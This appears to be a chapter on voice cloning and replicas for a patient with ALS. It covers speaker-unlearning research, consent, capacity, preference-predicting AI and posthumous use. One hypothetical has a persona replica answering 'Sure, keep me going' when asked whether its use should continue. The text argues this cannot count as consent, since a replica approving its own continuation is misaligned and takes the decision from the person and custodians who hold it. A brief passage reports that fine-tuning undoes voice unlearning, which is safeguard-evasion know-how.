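Keeping a person's recordings out of the training data would do little to stop a model from copying their voice. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a speech model called VoiceBox on about 50,000 hours of speech, then retrained it from scratch without ten of the speakers. Given three-second samples of those ten people, the retrained model copied their voices almost as well as the original had. The average similarity between clone and sample fell only from 0.708 to 0.687. For comparison, two real recordings of the same person averaged 0.66, and recordings of different people averaged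 0.09.

To make a model stop copying someone, a developer has to teach it to treat that person's voice differently, which researchers call speaker unlearning. Kim and colleagues used the fact that VoiceBox can also read a text without a voice sample, in which case it speaks in a more or less random voice. They trained a copy of the model to do the same whenever it received a sample from one of the ten people:

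θ⁻(*x*, *y*) ≈ θ(*y*).

Here θ is the original model, θ⁻ the retrained copy, *x* the sample of the person's voice and *y* the text. With samples from everyone else, the copy was still trained to clone voices as usual. The team wanted random voices because a stranger could easily reverse a fixed disguise, such as a higher pitch.

Similarity for the ten speakers fell to 0.169, within the usual range for two different people. On a five-point scale, 25 listeners rated the likeness at 1.28, compared with 4.44 before. The team also measured whether the replacement voices were random:

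spk-ZRF = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ JSDᵢ.

For each of *n* sentences, Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the retrained model's voice differs from one the original model produces without a sample. A score of 1 would mean the voices match. The unmodified model scored 0.846 and unlearning raised this only to 0.871, so the score separates success from failure much less clearly than similarity does.

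Clones of other people's voices became slightly worse. Their similarity fell from 0.649 to 0.631, or 2.8 per cent, and the rate of wrong words rose from 2.1 to 2.5 per cent. The model also got a little worse at repairing noisy recordings and produced less varied voices when it had no sample to copy. Unlearning took 145,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 to train the original model, so a company could hardly repeat it for every request.

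Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, got much weaker results when they rebuilt this method on another model, F5-TTS. Similarity fell only from 0.657 to 0.510 for people who had opted out, and it also fell from 0.678 to 0.549 for everyone else. Training took 430 hours on two graphics processors. They also write that the method cannot handle people outside the training data, although Kim and colleagues had tested one such speaker and reduced the similarity from 0.678 to 0.186.

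Lee and colleagues' own system, TruS, needs no training and intervenes while the model is generating speech. It compares the model's internal values for the person who opted out with the average for 30 other speakers. The difference gives a direction, **S**, that represents what is distinctive about the voice. At selected points, the software then changes the internal values **X** to

**X** − α(**X** · **S**)**S**.

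Since **S** has length 1, setting α to 1 would remove exactly the part of **X** that lies in the direction of **S**. The team used 1.2, which leaves a small component in the opposite direction. Other people's clones don't change, because the software acts only on requests for a voice on its opt-out list. For people on the list who were not in the training data, similarity fell only from 0.668 to 0.488, and the rate of wrong words rose from 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. If the two teams' scores are comparable, 0.488 is still closer to the score for the same person than to the score for different people.

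TruS also has to keep a representation of each voice it blocks, as does the opt-out system for speech recognition in *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), which uses short voice samples to keep a person's words out of transcripts. Someone who wants a company to keep no record of their voice would therefore have to leave it a sample in order to be protected. Frank would need to register his voice from 2019 as well as his current one, since software may not recognise them as the same person's. He would also need an exemption for his own speech device, or the block would stop him from making a new clone.

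Blocking one person's voice could affect others who sound similar. Kim and colleagues tested speakers whose voices somewhat resembled a blocked one. Clones of these speakers were almost as good after the block (0.622) as before it (0.637). The researchers chose the speakers by similarity score, so the result may not hold for close relatives such as Brian and Bill, whom callers used to mix up.

Unlearning also gives limited protection against someone who has the model's files. When the team retrained the model on about 15 minutes of audio from each blocked speaker, it could copy their voices again, with a similarity of 0.735, though it became bad at copying anyone else. One minute per speaker was not enough, so a voicemail might be too short, but a long union speech might work.

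Even a perfect block would apply to only one company's model. A shared registry could pass Frank's refusal to many companies at once. *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), by the law firm Venable, describes one such scheme, the Human Consent Standard. Venable points out that dishonest companies can decline to consult the registry, and that the standard gives people no new right to sue them.

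### When the clone is the person's only voice

A narrator who deletes her clone can still talk, but Frank may depend on his by the time he wants to withdraw consent, and he could lose the voice he prefers. He therefore has a reason to put up with terms he dislikes, and the provider has little reason to improve them.

A stock voice on the tablet reduces this pressure, as long as Frank has tried it and knows how to switch to it. A copy of his original recordings that the provider doesn't control also helps, because another company can use it to make a new clone, perhaps within minutes, if he deletes this one. But if he deletes the recordings too, he can't make them again, because his speech has changed. The therapist should therefore ask about the clone and the recordings separately, leaving the recordings until last.

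Frank also needs a way to revoke permission without relying on the clone. A phone call in his cloned voice would prove little, since anyone with the tablet could make it, and a careful company might treat it as fraud. A request typed into his account shows only that somebody was logged in. If the person he wants to shut out also sets up his tablet each morning, they could delete his request or fake one.

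ElevenLabs accepts requests through the account, an online form or email. It lets Californians appoint an agent to request deletion, but it asks for proof of the agent's authority and may also check the customer's identity. People in India can nominate somebody to exercise their rights after they die or become incapacitated. The policy mentions neither arrangement for Massachusetts, where Frank lives.

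His clinic could help with this. While he can still talk, Frank and his therapist could agree on a signal that needs no device, such as looking at a red card on the wall. He could use it at any appointment or video call to ask for time alone with her. She would then use a letter board or the paired yes-and-no questions from the consent discussion to find out what he wants to stop, and send the request from the clinic's address. The provider should know about this arrangement from the start, and the record should name a second person who can take over if the therapist leaves. Whether Frank's custodian may revoke consent for him if he can no longer decide for himself is a separate matter.

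Acting on a false request could silence Frank, and ignoring a real one could let somebody keep misusing his voice. The provider should immediately block new logins, file exports and everyone else's access, but leave the clone working on Frank's own tablet until he confirms the request. If he fears that somebody is misusing the tablet itself, the therapist can help him switch to the stock voice that day.

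### Pausing, waiting, withdrawing in part and deleting

| Option | What happens | Can Frank reverse it? | When it suits him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The clone produces no new speech, but the provider keeps the files | Yes | He suspects misuse or hasn't made up his mind |
| Waiting period | The clone stops now, and the provider deletes it on a set date unless he cancels | Until that date | He wants it gone but is upset or under pressure |
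| Selective withdrawal | One use, one user or the training stops, and the clone goes on working | Usually | He objects to something specific |
| Immediate deletion | The provider deletes the voice and the uploaded audio without delay | Only by making a new clone from recordings he kept | His decision is settled, or leaving the files there is dangerous |

Selective withdrawal should be the usual choice for someone who talks through a clone, because it stops the uses they object to and lets them keep their voice. It works only if the provider has separate controls for different uses.

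A pause is easy to build, but customers may get one only as a side effect of changing plans. According to ElevenLabs' *What happens to my cloned voices when I downgrade the tier?*, a customer who moves to a cheaper plan can lose the use of a professional clone while the company continues to store it. That kind of pause doesn't reduce the risk of a leak. A useful pause would have its own button, leave the stock voice working and remind Frank after about a month that the files are still there.

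The library's notice period protects other customers rather than the voice's owner. They get time to find a new voice and can keep using the old one while its owner waits. For a patient, use of the replica should stop before the wait begins, and the wait should protect only against regret. A two-week wait would give Frank time to see his therapist. He should be able to skip it, particularly if somebody has broken into the account, because a compulsory delay would let the provider overrule a decision he has already made.

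After talking to Nina, Frank fills in part of the blank line at his February review: "If I ask you to delete my voice, cut off everyone else that day and put me on the stock voice. Delete the clone after two weeks unless I say I've changed my mind. Don't touch the old recordings without asking me again." He leaves open what should happen if he can no longer answer.

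## Deciding for a person who has lost mental capacity

ALS could prevent Frank Dubiel from answering in two ways. It could change his thinking so that he no longer understood what deleting a voice clone meant, or it could take away every movement he uses to signal while his mind stayed clear. If he loses only his speech, he can still decide, as long as he can answer with his eyes and somebody gives him the time and equipment.

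Capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time, so a clinician who writes "Frank lacks capacity" should specify both. Frank might be able to decide that Ray may not use his voice, but not be able to weigh a licence that lets a company develop new products from his recordings. Weak breathing at night can leave people with ALS drowsy and confused in the morning, so Frank may understand a question at three in the afternoon that he couldn't follow at nine that morning. Carol may think he is foolish to want the clone deleted because he is sick of hearing it, but her opinion doesn't show that he lacks the capacity to decide.

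### Cognitive change in ALS

ALS can affect the mind, although doctors used to believe it did not. About half of patients develop cognitive or behavioural changes, according to *Cognitive and Behavioural Profile of SOD1-ALS Across the ALS-FTD Spectrum*, and a minority develop dementia. Among the 192 patients in *Alzheimer's Disease Co‐Pathology and Cognitive Impairment in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, 41 per cent had no such changes, 28 per cent had cognitive impairment, 8 per cent had behavioural changes and 8 per cent had both. The other 15 per cent met the criteria for frontotemporal dementia (FTD). A 2022 review, *Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, puts the proportion with FTD at 7 to 20 per cent.

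The figures for milder changes depend on the diagnostic criteria used. *Identifying Mild Behavioral and Neurocognitive Impairment in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* classified 201 patients by two sets of criteria. The established set classed 46 per cent as normal, while a more sensitive set classed only 15 per cent as normal. Both identified frontotemporal dementia (FTD) in 15 per cent.

None of these figures is a count of people who lack capacity. A patient who struggles to find words may still know exactly who should have his voice. Someone with frontotemporal dementia may remember every detail of a contract but not care what it allows.

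Cognitive tests can also pick up weakness of the mouth or hands. Their norms usually leave out people with serious speech or movement problems, as *A Comprehensive Overview of Neurophysiological Correlates of Cognitive Impairment* points out, and low mood can affect the results too. Verbal fluency was the most common deficit in the group of 192, affecting 35 per cent of those who took the test. In a fluency test, the patient produces as many words as possible beginning with a given letter, so slow speech alone could lower the score. The Edinburgh Cognitive and Behavioural ALS Screen, which the researchers used, corrects for this. The examiner also times the patient reading the same words back and calculates

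thinking time per word = (time allowed − time to read the words back) / number of words.

Suppose a patient with clear speech produces 12 words in 60 seconds, including 6 seconds to read them back. In the same time, Frank produces 6 words, including 36 seconds to read them back. Excluding reading time, the other patient spends 4.5 seconds thinking per word and Frank spends 4, although Frank produces half as many words.

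A conversation about a voice clone has no such correction, so the therapist should first check Frank's yes-and-no signal, as in the consent discussion. If he doesn't answer, she should write "no answer" rather than "did not understand".

If a speech device's software turns a glance into a well-argued paragraph, the therapist may make the opposite mistake and credit Frank with reasoning he hasn't done. She should switch off suggested replies for the assessment and let him spell a few words himself. The RCSLT warns that a patient's cognition may change enough to affect their use of a device, and advises therapists to raise advance decisions while communication is easier.

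### What the custodian does

Frank has named Carol as his custodian. If he loses capacity for some decisions, her most urgent task is to make sure he can still speak. The Boston Children's Hospital handout lets patients choose to deactivate the clone's account immediately on incapacity, which would be a bad choice for anyone who still speaks through it. A man who can't understand a licence may still need to say that his leg hurts. Carol should keep the tablet charged, the subscription paid and a stock voice ready. She shouldn't edit what he says, even if it is rude or muddled. If FTD makes him offer money to strangers, she can arrange limits with the bank without restricting his use of the voice.

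Carol should refuse new uses that Frank never considered, such as a company's offer to turn his clone into a persona replica. If somebody logs in from an unknown computer, she can pause everyone else's access and leave the tablet working. Deletion needs more caution because she can't reverse it. In February Frank said what to do if he asked for deletion, but not what to do if he could no longer ask. Unless he adds an instruction, she should delete the clone only if keeping it is dangerous, and store the original recordings somewhere safe.

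The custodian may also want the voice more than anyone else does. In one comment in the Boston handout, someone whose partner used to say "I love you babe" all the time, and no longer does, wants to create that sentence in his voice and listen to it. It would be hard to call this misuse, but he might not want software to say it for him. Frank could record the sentence for Carol now, since his record already lets her play saved messages. A second person should have to agree to anything new that she would enjoy or profit from. Ray could do this if Frank names him as the substitute. Frank should also ask a lawyer for a power of attorney that mentions the voice account while he still has the capacity to sign one.

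### Recorded wishes, likely choices and present interests

Suppose Nina is turning 30, and Carol wants Frank's clone to read out a birthday message she has written. Frank will be in the room. His record lets Carol type for him only when he is present and has nodded, but he no longer nods reliably. Under "If Frank cannot decide", the record lists new sentences as undecided. Carol has looked for a recorded wish and found none.

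She could then ask what Frank would choose, an approach lawyers and ethicists call substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question, what the patient would have decided if he still could, and a moral claim, that others should act on the answer. If Frank gave a speech at each of Nina's birthdays, he would probably say yes.

Carol could instead ask what would be best for Frank now. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes this best-interests standard as choosing whatever most promotes the patient's overall well-being, and notes that the patient's preferences matter under this standard too. If Frank turned away the last time he heard his clone, the message could spoil the party for him.

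If Frank left a clear instruction that fits the situation, Carol should normally put it first, because only the instruction is his own decision. Without one, she should go by what she knows of him, and stop if he looks upset. She can also avoid the problem by reading the message in her own voice.

### A ban on something he now enjoys

The case is harder when a clear instruction seems to make the person worse off. Suppose that two years from now Frank has frontotemporal dementia (FTD) and can't follow an explanation of what a persona replica is. Ray, who never saw the consent record, has built one from their old messages. It tells garage stories in Frank's voice, and Frank laughs and looks at the tablet for more, but his record forbids exactly this.

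The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended following a person's earlier wishes in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished experiential interests, in pleasure and comfort, from critical interests, in living by the values that a person believes make a life good. His best-known example is Margo, a cheerful woman with Alzheimer's disease. Dworkin imagined that she had once signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness, and argued that respecting her autonomy meant following it. In his view, autonomy protects a person's ability to shape a whole life, and Margo could no longer form a new opinion about hers. By this reasoning, Frank's ban stands because he didn't want software to put words in his mouth, and laughing at the result isn't a reconsidered judgement.

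Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that people write such instructions with little idea of what their later life will be like. Margo can't learn more and change her mind, as someone with capacity could. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much about the shape of their whole lives as Dworkin supposed, and thought that carers should attend to the patient as she is now. Drawing on Parfit, she also raised the possibility that dementia weakens the psychological links between the earlier and later self so much that the earlier person would be giving orders to somebody else.

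Research on treatment preferences partly supports Dresser. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable but about 30 per cent changed unpredictably. Frank's ban is therefore good evidence of what he wanted in 2026 but weaker evidence of what he would want after two years of illness.

But Dresser's reply is persuasive largely because Margo could lose a life she enjoys if her document is followed. Frank would lose only an amusement, and Carol may find a substitute for it. She should first check that he is amused, because ALS can cause laughter that doesn't match what a person feels. She can watch whether he looks for the tablet when it's off and whether he is calm after it has been on. Then she can play him real recordings of his own stories, or have Ray tell them. If he likes these as much, she can follow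 the ban without depriving him of anything.

If nothing except the replica works, Carol needs to know why he banned it. He may have feared that Nina would mistake its words for his, in which case Ray could play it when she isn't there. But if he found the whole idea degrading, playing it privately would still go against his wishes, and a pleasant afternoon would not settle the matter.

The ban should then stand. Frank's record includes his reason for refusing the voice library but not his reason for refusing a persona replica, so his therapist should ask him for it while he can still answer. She should also ask whether Carol may relax a refusal if he later seems to enjoy what he refused.

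Distress is easier to deal with. If Frank cries or turns away when Carol plays a message that he allowed, she should stop, because his recorded permission never obliged her to play it.

### Software that predicts treatment choices

Carol may also have to make medical decisions for Frank. Relatives and other proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases, according to research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025). A persona replica draws on years of Frank's writing, so a doctor might be tempted to ask it what he would want.

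In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed the P4, a language model that would predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would want, how much say they would give their family, and how sure they would be. Developers would fine-tune it on the patient's emails, medical records and questionnaire answers, or on choices the patient had made between hypothetical outcomes. Earp and colleagues want its use to be voluntary wherever possible. Where relatives have the legal authority to decide, they would also decide what part the prediction should play.

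The proposal responds to criticism of an older idea. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler wanted to predict a patient's choice from surveys of other people. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists age, education and religion among the characteristics they had in mind. Critics objected that such a system would treat the patient as a member of a group and ignore the patient's own reasons.

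Nobody had completed and formally tested a P4 by April 2026, but researchers have tried related systems. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic facts, another from information likely to be in medical records and a third from richer personal preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, and accuracy reached 70.6 per cent. Even at that accuracy, nearly three in ten predictions were wrong, and a wrong prediction may lead to an unwanted death or an unwanted resuscitation.

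In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports a similar accuracy of 70.5 per cent for GPT-4, a much older model than today's. In one experiment, giving it ten of a person's earlier answers instead of five raised its accuracy from 53 to 64 per cent, but giving it more than ten helped little.

Sim and colleagues asked 15 people in Singapore to train an AI proxy. Each described their values, then chose whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios, and only then saw the proxy's recommendations. They agreed with the proxy in 65 of 75 cases, or 87 per cent, but in nine of those they had first chosen differently and sided with the proxy after seeing its recommendation. The proxy therefore matched only 56 of the 75 original choices, or 75 per cent. Based on the published answers, guessing the most popular choice in each scenario would have matched 53.

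In the nine reversals, people may have reconsidered after reading a good argument, which is useful while they can still argue back. The reversals also show why a person's later agreement is a poor measure of how well the proxy predicted their choice. The proxy may be most useful to people with nobody to speak for them, and six of the 15 participants could not name a person they trusted to do so.

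### Quotations or predictions

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if a patient's messages reveal what the patient wanted, doctors and relatives should read them. If the messages don't reveal it, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people and still sound like the patient.

In Marchegiani's example, Alice has long belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. She has recently told a friend that she has doubts, but repeats the old view to her family because she fears their judgement. A fine-tuned model would probably reproduce the view that appears more often. Marchegiani instead proposes software that would retrieve both statements word for word, with their dates and recipients. This would reveal Alice's doubts to the family she hid them from, so Marchegiani suggests that someone bound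 by confidentiality could review the results first.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, suggest that a P4 could give reasons that people can check, such as an old email about a friend's father who had a stroke. But a fine-tuned model might invent such an email, so people would need retrieval to find the original. Marchegiani's argument is less convincing for patients who left many weak clues but no clear statement, because a model might combine these clues better than a tired relative could. Frank's doctors should read the quotations first and treat any prediction as a supplement. The prediction should be worded neutrally, because hearing Frank's own voice plead to be allowed to die would move Carol far more than the evidence could justify.

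Nobody can ask a patient who has lost capacity whether a prediction of their wishes is right, and even a patient who recovers may have changed. Earp and colleagues therefore propose testing how well predictors and relatives guess the choices of people who still have capacity, using the same hypothetical scenarios for both. They also say that using a predictor should be optional and that people should remain responsible for the decision, in response to the worry that families would feel unable to contradict a machine.

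### Why a replica cannot renew its own permission

A prediction doesn't settle which of a patient's wishes should count, so somebody has to make that judgement and answer for it. Earp and colleagues would have the system follow a patient's deeper values and recommend a drip, even if the patient's terror of needles would have made them refuse it. Weissglass and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictions to help work out a patient's best interests, which also leaves the judgement to people.

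Marchegiani discusses an objection by the philosopher Marco Annoni, who argues that even a correct prediction of a patient's preference isn't self-determination, because the patient hasn't expressed that preference through their own act. Carol may know that Frank would lend Ray the truck, but Ray doesn't have permission until Frank or someone authorized to act for him gives it.

Now suppose Frank did approve a persona replica for the apprentices, to run until the end of their training year. By that date he can no longer decide, so the provider asks the replica whether it should continue. It answers, "Sure, keep me going." This can't be Frank's consent, because the replica can't acquire authority to extend its own use by claiming it. If Frank gave it that authority earlier, the permission comes from his instruction, and Carol should look at that.

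The answer may not even be good evidence of what he would want. If *p* is the probability that Frank would agree, and the replica says yes with probability *a* when he would agree and *b* when he would refuse, then after a yes the probability that he would agree is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that he would agree, and an agreeable replica says yes 95 per cent of the time when he would agree and 80 per cent of the time when he would refuse. A yes from the replica raises the probability that he would agree to only 54 per cent. The provider, which earns money if the replica continues, can also change *b* by rewriting the replica's instructions.

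Doctors sometimes have to act on a guess about an unconscious patient's wishes because waiting could kill him. Stopping the apprentices' replica on the agreed date would cause no comparable harm.

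## Deciding whether a replica may be used after death

Frank Dubiel's consent record lets Carol and Nina play his saved messages after he dies, but leaves open whether anyone may make his clone say something new. The patients and relatives quoted in the handout from Boston Children's Hospital want different things. One family would like to play a message they wrote, in the patient's voice, at his memorial service. Another relative is certain the patient would want to give a toast at their daughter's wedding and can "make sure he does". One patient finds the idea of messages "that I never really said" creepy. Another person wants the login details deleted at death and says anyone who misses the voice can listen to old recordings. Someone else doesn't care whether the family keeps the clone, and likes to imagine them laughing at it.

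The requests to have a patient's voice say something new came from relatives, and the patients who raised the subject objected. The few comments the hospital prints can't show how common either view is, but they are a good reason to ask the patient as well as the family. One patient compared the voice to photographs and films, which belong to particular moments. This patient was willing to let people keep the recorded statements, but thought that using the voice to express somebody else's thoughts would be like doctoring a picture.

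One patient offered the voice to a stranger who couldn't make their own, as long as they "don't mind sounding like a bozo south shore guy". Bill made a similar gift to his cousin Brian, but Bill was alive and could change his mind. A dead donor can't object to what the recipient says, so the donor has to accept in advance that the recipient needs to be able to swear and complain like anyone else. The permission should also have no end date, because the recipient would lose their voice when it expired. It would be kind to tell the donor's family, who might otherwise hear his voice unexpectedly in public.

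### A eulogy in the dead woman's own voice

In *Delivering a eulogy using voice design*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes J, a 72-year-old patient in London. By the time J was diagnosed with progressive bulbar palsy, her speech had deteriorated too far for ordinary voice banking. But she had recorded voice memos for her friends during the COVID-19 lockdowns, and her phone still held at least 20 minutes of usable speech. The company Speak Unique used the memos to build a voice that O'Sullivan's team thought was the "spitting image" of hers. J died just before they could install it.

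J's executors all thought she would have approved of speaking "from beyond the grave". Friends wrote a eulogy, the therapists helped the executors generate it in her voice, and mourners heard it in her local church. The provider's terms required people to identify artificial voices clearly but did not otherwise cover the situation. One friend said the eulogy brought J very close, and that it helped that "the words were absolutely her". Her friends had written those words, so a good script in a familiar voice can make listeners forget who wrote it.

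O'Sullivan quotes only people who approved, and mentions no permission from J herself. J's morbid sense of humour was reasonable evidence of what she would have wanted, though weaker than an instruction from her. The risk was small because the voice was used once, for people who had known her, to read a text that her friends had written beforehand. Using a persona replica that the same friends could question for years would require much stronger evidence of her wishes.

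### Whether anyone can wrong the dead

Suppose J had told a neighbour she would loathe the idea. Even then, it is hard to say whom the eulogy would have wronged, since J never heard it. The philosopher Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and once it comes we no longer exist. If he was right, a dead person cannot suffer from the misuse of their voice.

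Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) and earlier work that to harm people is to set back their interests, which can happen without their suffering or even knowing about it. If someone spreads a lie about you in a distant town and you never find out, your interest in a good name has still been set back. Some interests, including that one, can be fulfilled or set back after death.

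But an interest must belong to somebody. In "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984), George Pitcher distinguished the person as she was while alive from the body that remains. He argued that only the living person can suffer a misfortune, but a later event can make it true that she was going to suffer one. Pitcher denied that this requires the later event to cause anything in the past. If the world ended during the next president's term, that would make it true today that the current president is the second-to-last. Similarly, a misuse of J's recordings in 2025 would make it true of J, as she talked into her phone in lockdown, that her voice would one day be used for a purpose she detested. Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression?* (2025) quotes legal scholars who similarly ask whether AI copies of the dead harm the "antemortem persona".

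Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that a person's interests end at death. Joan Callahan argued in 1987 that we feel we have wronged the dead because we picture them as they were in life. Such critics find it strange to call a fact a misfortune for J if it made no difference to any day J lived. Defenders of Feinberg can point to a man whose wife deceives him for decades and who dies without suspecting it. His days felt no worse than if she had been faithful, yet many people would say his life went worse.

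The dispute therefore depends largely on whether anything can be bad for people without affecting their experience. Anyone who thinks it can has little reason to make an exception for events after death, but those who disagree need other grounds for limiting what the living do with a dead person's voice. One ground, which Partridge proposed, is that living people benefit from a practice of keeping faith with the dead, since it lets them make plans that outlast them. Other possible grounds are promises and respect for the memory of the dead.

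### Forgiveness in an Arizona courtroom

The case of Christopher Pelkey, discussed in *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025), is a good test of these ideas. Another man killed Pelkey in a road-rage incident, and in 2025 Pelkey's family used AI to make a video of him for the sentencing hearing. In the video, the replica addressed his killer with forgiving words that Pelkey himself never said. The judge said he "loved that AI".

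On Feinberg's and Pitcher's view, whether this wronged Pelkey depends on what he cared about. If he had tried to live as a forgiving man, the video may even have served his interests. Spitale and Germani object that the experience of dying might have changed his outlook, and no archive could contain that experience. His family knew him only as he was before the shooting, so they had no evidence of whether he would still have been forgiving after it.

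If only promises limit how a replica may be used after death, nothing Spitale and Germani report ruled out the video of Pelkey, because they mention no promise that it broke. A promise to Pelkey never to attribute invented words to him would have ruled it out, but many people die without anyone having raised the question with them.

The interests of the living can conflict. In this case, the family wanted the court to hear from him, while the killer had an interest in a sentence based on evidence. Private use at home involves fewer competing interests and can bring real comfort. Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. 'Ghost' of a Deceased Loved One?* reports a 2026 study in which 16 people were "largely positive" about their conversations with replicas of the dead. That is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to show how often such conversations do harm.

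But the interests of the living, taken alone, would permit too much. *His Name, Their Judgment* (2026) analyses an argument among readers about an AI version of an adviser named Zhang, which appeared, by one reader's count, sixteen days after his death. Its defenders said a free tool would help ordinary people and might fit Zhang's own commitments. Others asked whether his family or company had agreed. If only usefulness mattered, a replica could give advice under Zhang's name that he would have thought wrong, provided it helped people. Its makers could avoid the problem by offering the same advice under their own names.

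Respect for memory rules out adding false statements to the record of a life, even kind ones. Under this principle, Pelkey's family could have played a real recording of him, or read their own statement saying they believed he would have forgiven the man. Spitale and Germani similarly want replicas of the dead to preserve what people said without inventing more. The principle works less well for J's funeral, because everyone there presumably knew she had not written her own eulogy. A label can make invented words honest, but only while it stays attached to the audio.

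A recorded refusal makes the decision easier on nearly all these views. It is good evidence of the person's interests, and it gives relatives a definite request that they can promise to honour. People who want their own refusals honoured also have a reason to respect it. If there is no recorded refusal, someone has to choose a default.

### What people say they want

For *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (2026), Lu, Yang and colleagues interviewed 25 adults, all graduates, in Guangdong, China, in October 2024 about AI replicas of the dead. Whether participants found a replica acceptable depended largely on who would use it and when. Some questioned whether a replica could represent the dead person's "free will".

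In an experiment published in 2024, the legal scholar Iwasaki measured how much a dead person's wishes matter to other people. The participants, 222 American adults, read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car crash. Her friends are considering a service that would recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, recordings and pictures. Participants judged how socially acceptable this was when nobody knew Catherine's wishes, and again assuming her parents had agreed. Iwasaki then told each participant, at random, either that Catherine had agreed while alive or that she had refused.

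| What participants knew | Acceptable | Neutral | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Catherine's wishes | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.6% |
| Her parents had agreed | 27.0% | 16.2% | 56.8% |
| Catherine had agreed | 57.9% | 16.7% | 25.4% |
| Catherine had refused | 2.8% | 8.3% | 88.9% |

People treated silence much more like a refusal than like consent. Agreement from Catherine's parents raised acceptance only about a third as much as her own did, and a quarter of participants objected even when she had agreed. The question included an instruction to bear in mind "major concerns such as ethics and privacy", which may have lowered all the ratings. An android ordered by friends is also more startling than a clone that reads a toast.

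When respondents imagined themselves as Catherine, 28 per cent would have agreed to their own recreation, 59 per cent would not and the rest were neutral. When they imagined themselves as her parents, only 17 per cent would have agreed to it.

Newer commercial polls are less consistent. Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one* reports a survey by Willful, an online estate planning company, in which 76 per cent of Ontario respondents did not want their partner turned into a chatbot and 6 per cent wanted to keep chatting with a loved one. The article gives no sample size. In an EduBrain survey of 3,000 people, reported by TechRadar, one in three millennials and one in four members of Generation Z wanted to preserve themselves with AI, compared with 10 per cent of Generation X. In a 2024 survey by the cybersecurity firm Kaspersky, reported in PYMNTS's *Forever Online*,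 38 per cent thought it unacceptable to create a digital identity of a dead person and 35 per cent thought it acceptable.

The polls asked different people different questions, so their percentages don't show a trend. EduBrain also found that 27 per cent of Generation Z and 23 per cent of millennials would want to immortalise their relatives. Some of those relatives presumably belong to the generation in which only a tenth want to be immortalised themselves.

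Survey questions about chatbots, androids and "digital identities" are also a poor guide to the choice facing Carol, who would be typing words for a voice clone to speak. *Postmortem Voice Cloning* (Vander Loop, 2025), a short conference paper specifically about voices, considers people's views on who owns a cloned voice after death and on the harm that deception can cause. Future surveys should ask separately about old recordings, a relative's words in the person's voice, and a persona replica's own words, because the Boston patients' comments suggest that people would answer these differently.

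### When nobody recorded a wish

Deleting the provider's files by default would protect the dead from nearly every misuse of those files. It would also destroy the voice, and possibly the only copy of the original recordings, before anybody could look for the person's wishes. If private family use were the default, Carol could keep everything and make new speech at home. That suits families like Frank's, but it would have horrified the Boston patient who wanted to keep the clone from a son with mental illness.

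The third option is to permit use unless the person refused, which is fair only to people who had a chance to refuse. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) describes how someone used the chatbot platform Character.AI to imitate Jennifer Crecente, a young woman whom a former boyfriend had murdered in 2006. She could hardly have left instructions about a technology that did not exist. After a public outcry, the company acknowledged that the chatbot broke its rules.

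Suppose that 1,000 people die, of whom 40 per cent wanted a replica and 60 per cent did not, and that one in five people in each group recorded their wish. Among those who left no record, 320 wanted a replica and 480 did not. A default of no would deny a replica to the 320 who wanted one, while a default of yes would allow replicas of the 480 who did not.

If both mistakes are equally bad, "no" is the better default, because it disappoints 320 people while "yes" overrides 480. If disappointing one person is *k* times as bad as overriding one, "yes" becomes better when 320*k* is greater than 480, or *k* is more than 1.5. With the shares from Iwasaki's survey, excluding neutral answers, *k* would have to be more than about 2.1. There is a good case for putting *k* below 1, because a family that kept the recordings can still create a replica if a permission turns up later, but a speech that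 mourners have already heard can't be undone. If the dead have no interests, though, neither group is harmed, and the calculation should use the gains and losses of the living instead.

The result also depends on who records their wishes. If half of those who object recorded their wishes, but only one in five of those who want a replica did, a default of yes would override 300 people and a default of no would disappoint 320. If both errors count equally, yes would be slightly better. Asking more people would help more than either default. If clinics and companies recorded the wishes of nine in ten people in each group, only 40 of the 1,000 would get the wrong result under a default of no, or 60 under a default of yes.

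Iwasaki reaches a tentative preference for a default of no by a different route, an economic model in which recording a wish takes effort *e*. People who would gain or lose less than *e* from their own replica don't bother, so the default decides only for them. If *N* is their share of the population, *b* their average gain and *f* the average gain to relatives, the advantage of no over yes is

*e*(*R* − *C*) − *N*(*b* + *f*).

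*R* is the share of people who would take the trouble to refuse if the default were yes, and *C* is the share who would take the trouble to consent if the default were no. The first part is the effort that a default of no saves if more people object than agree. The second part is the benefit lost under that default by not recreating the people who stayed silent.

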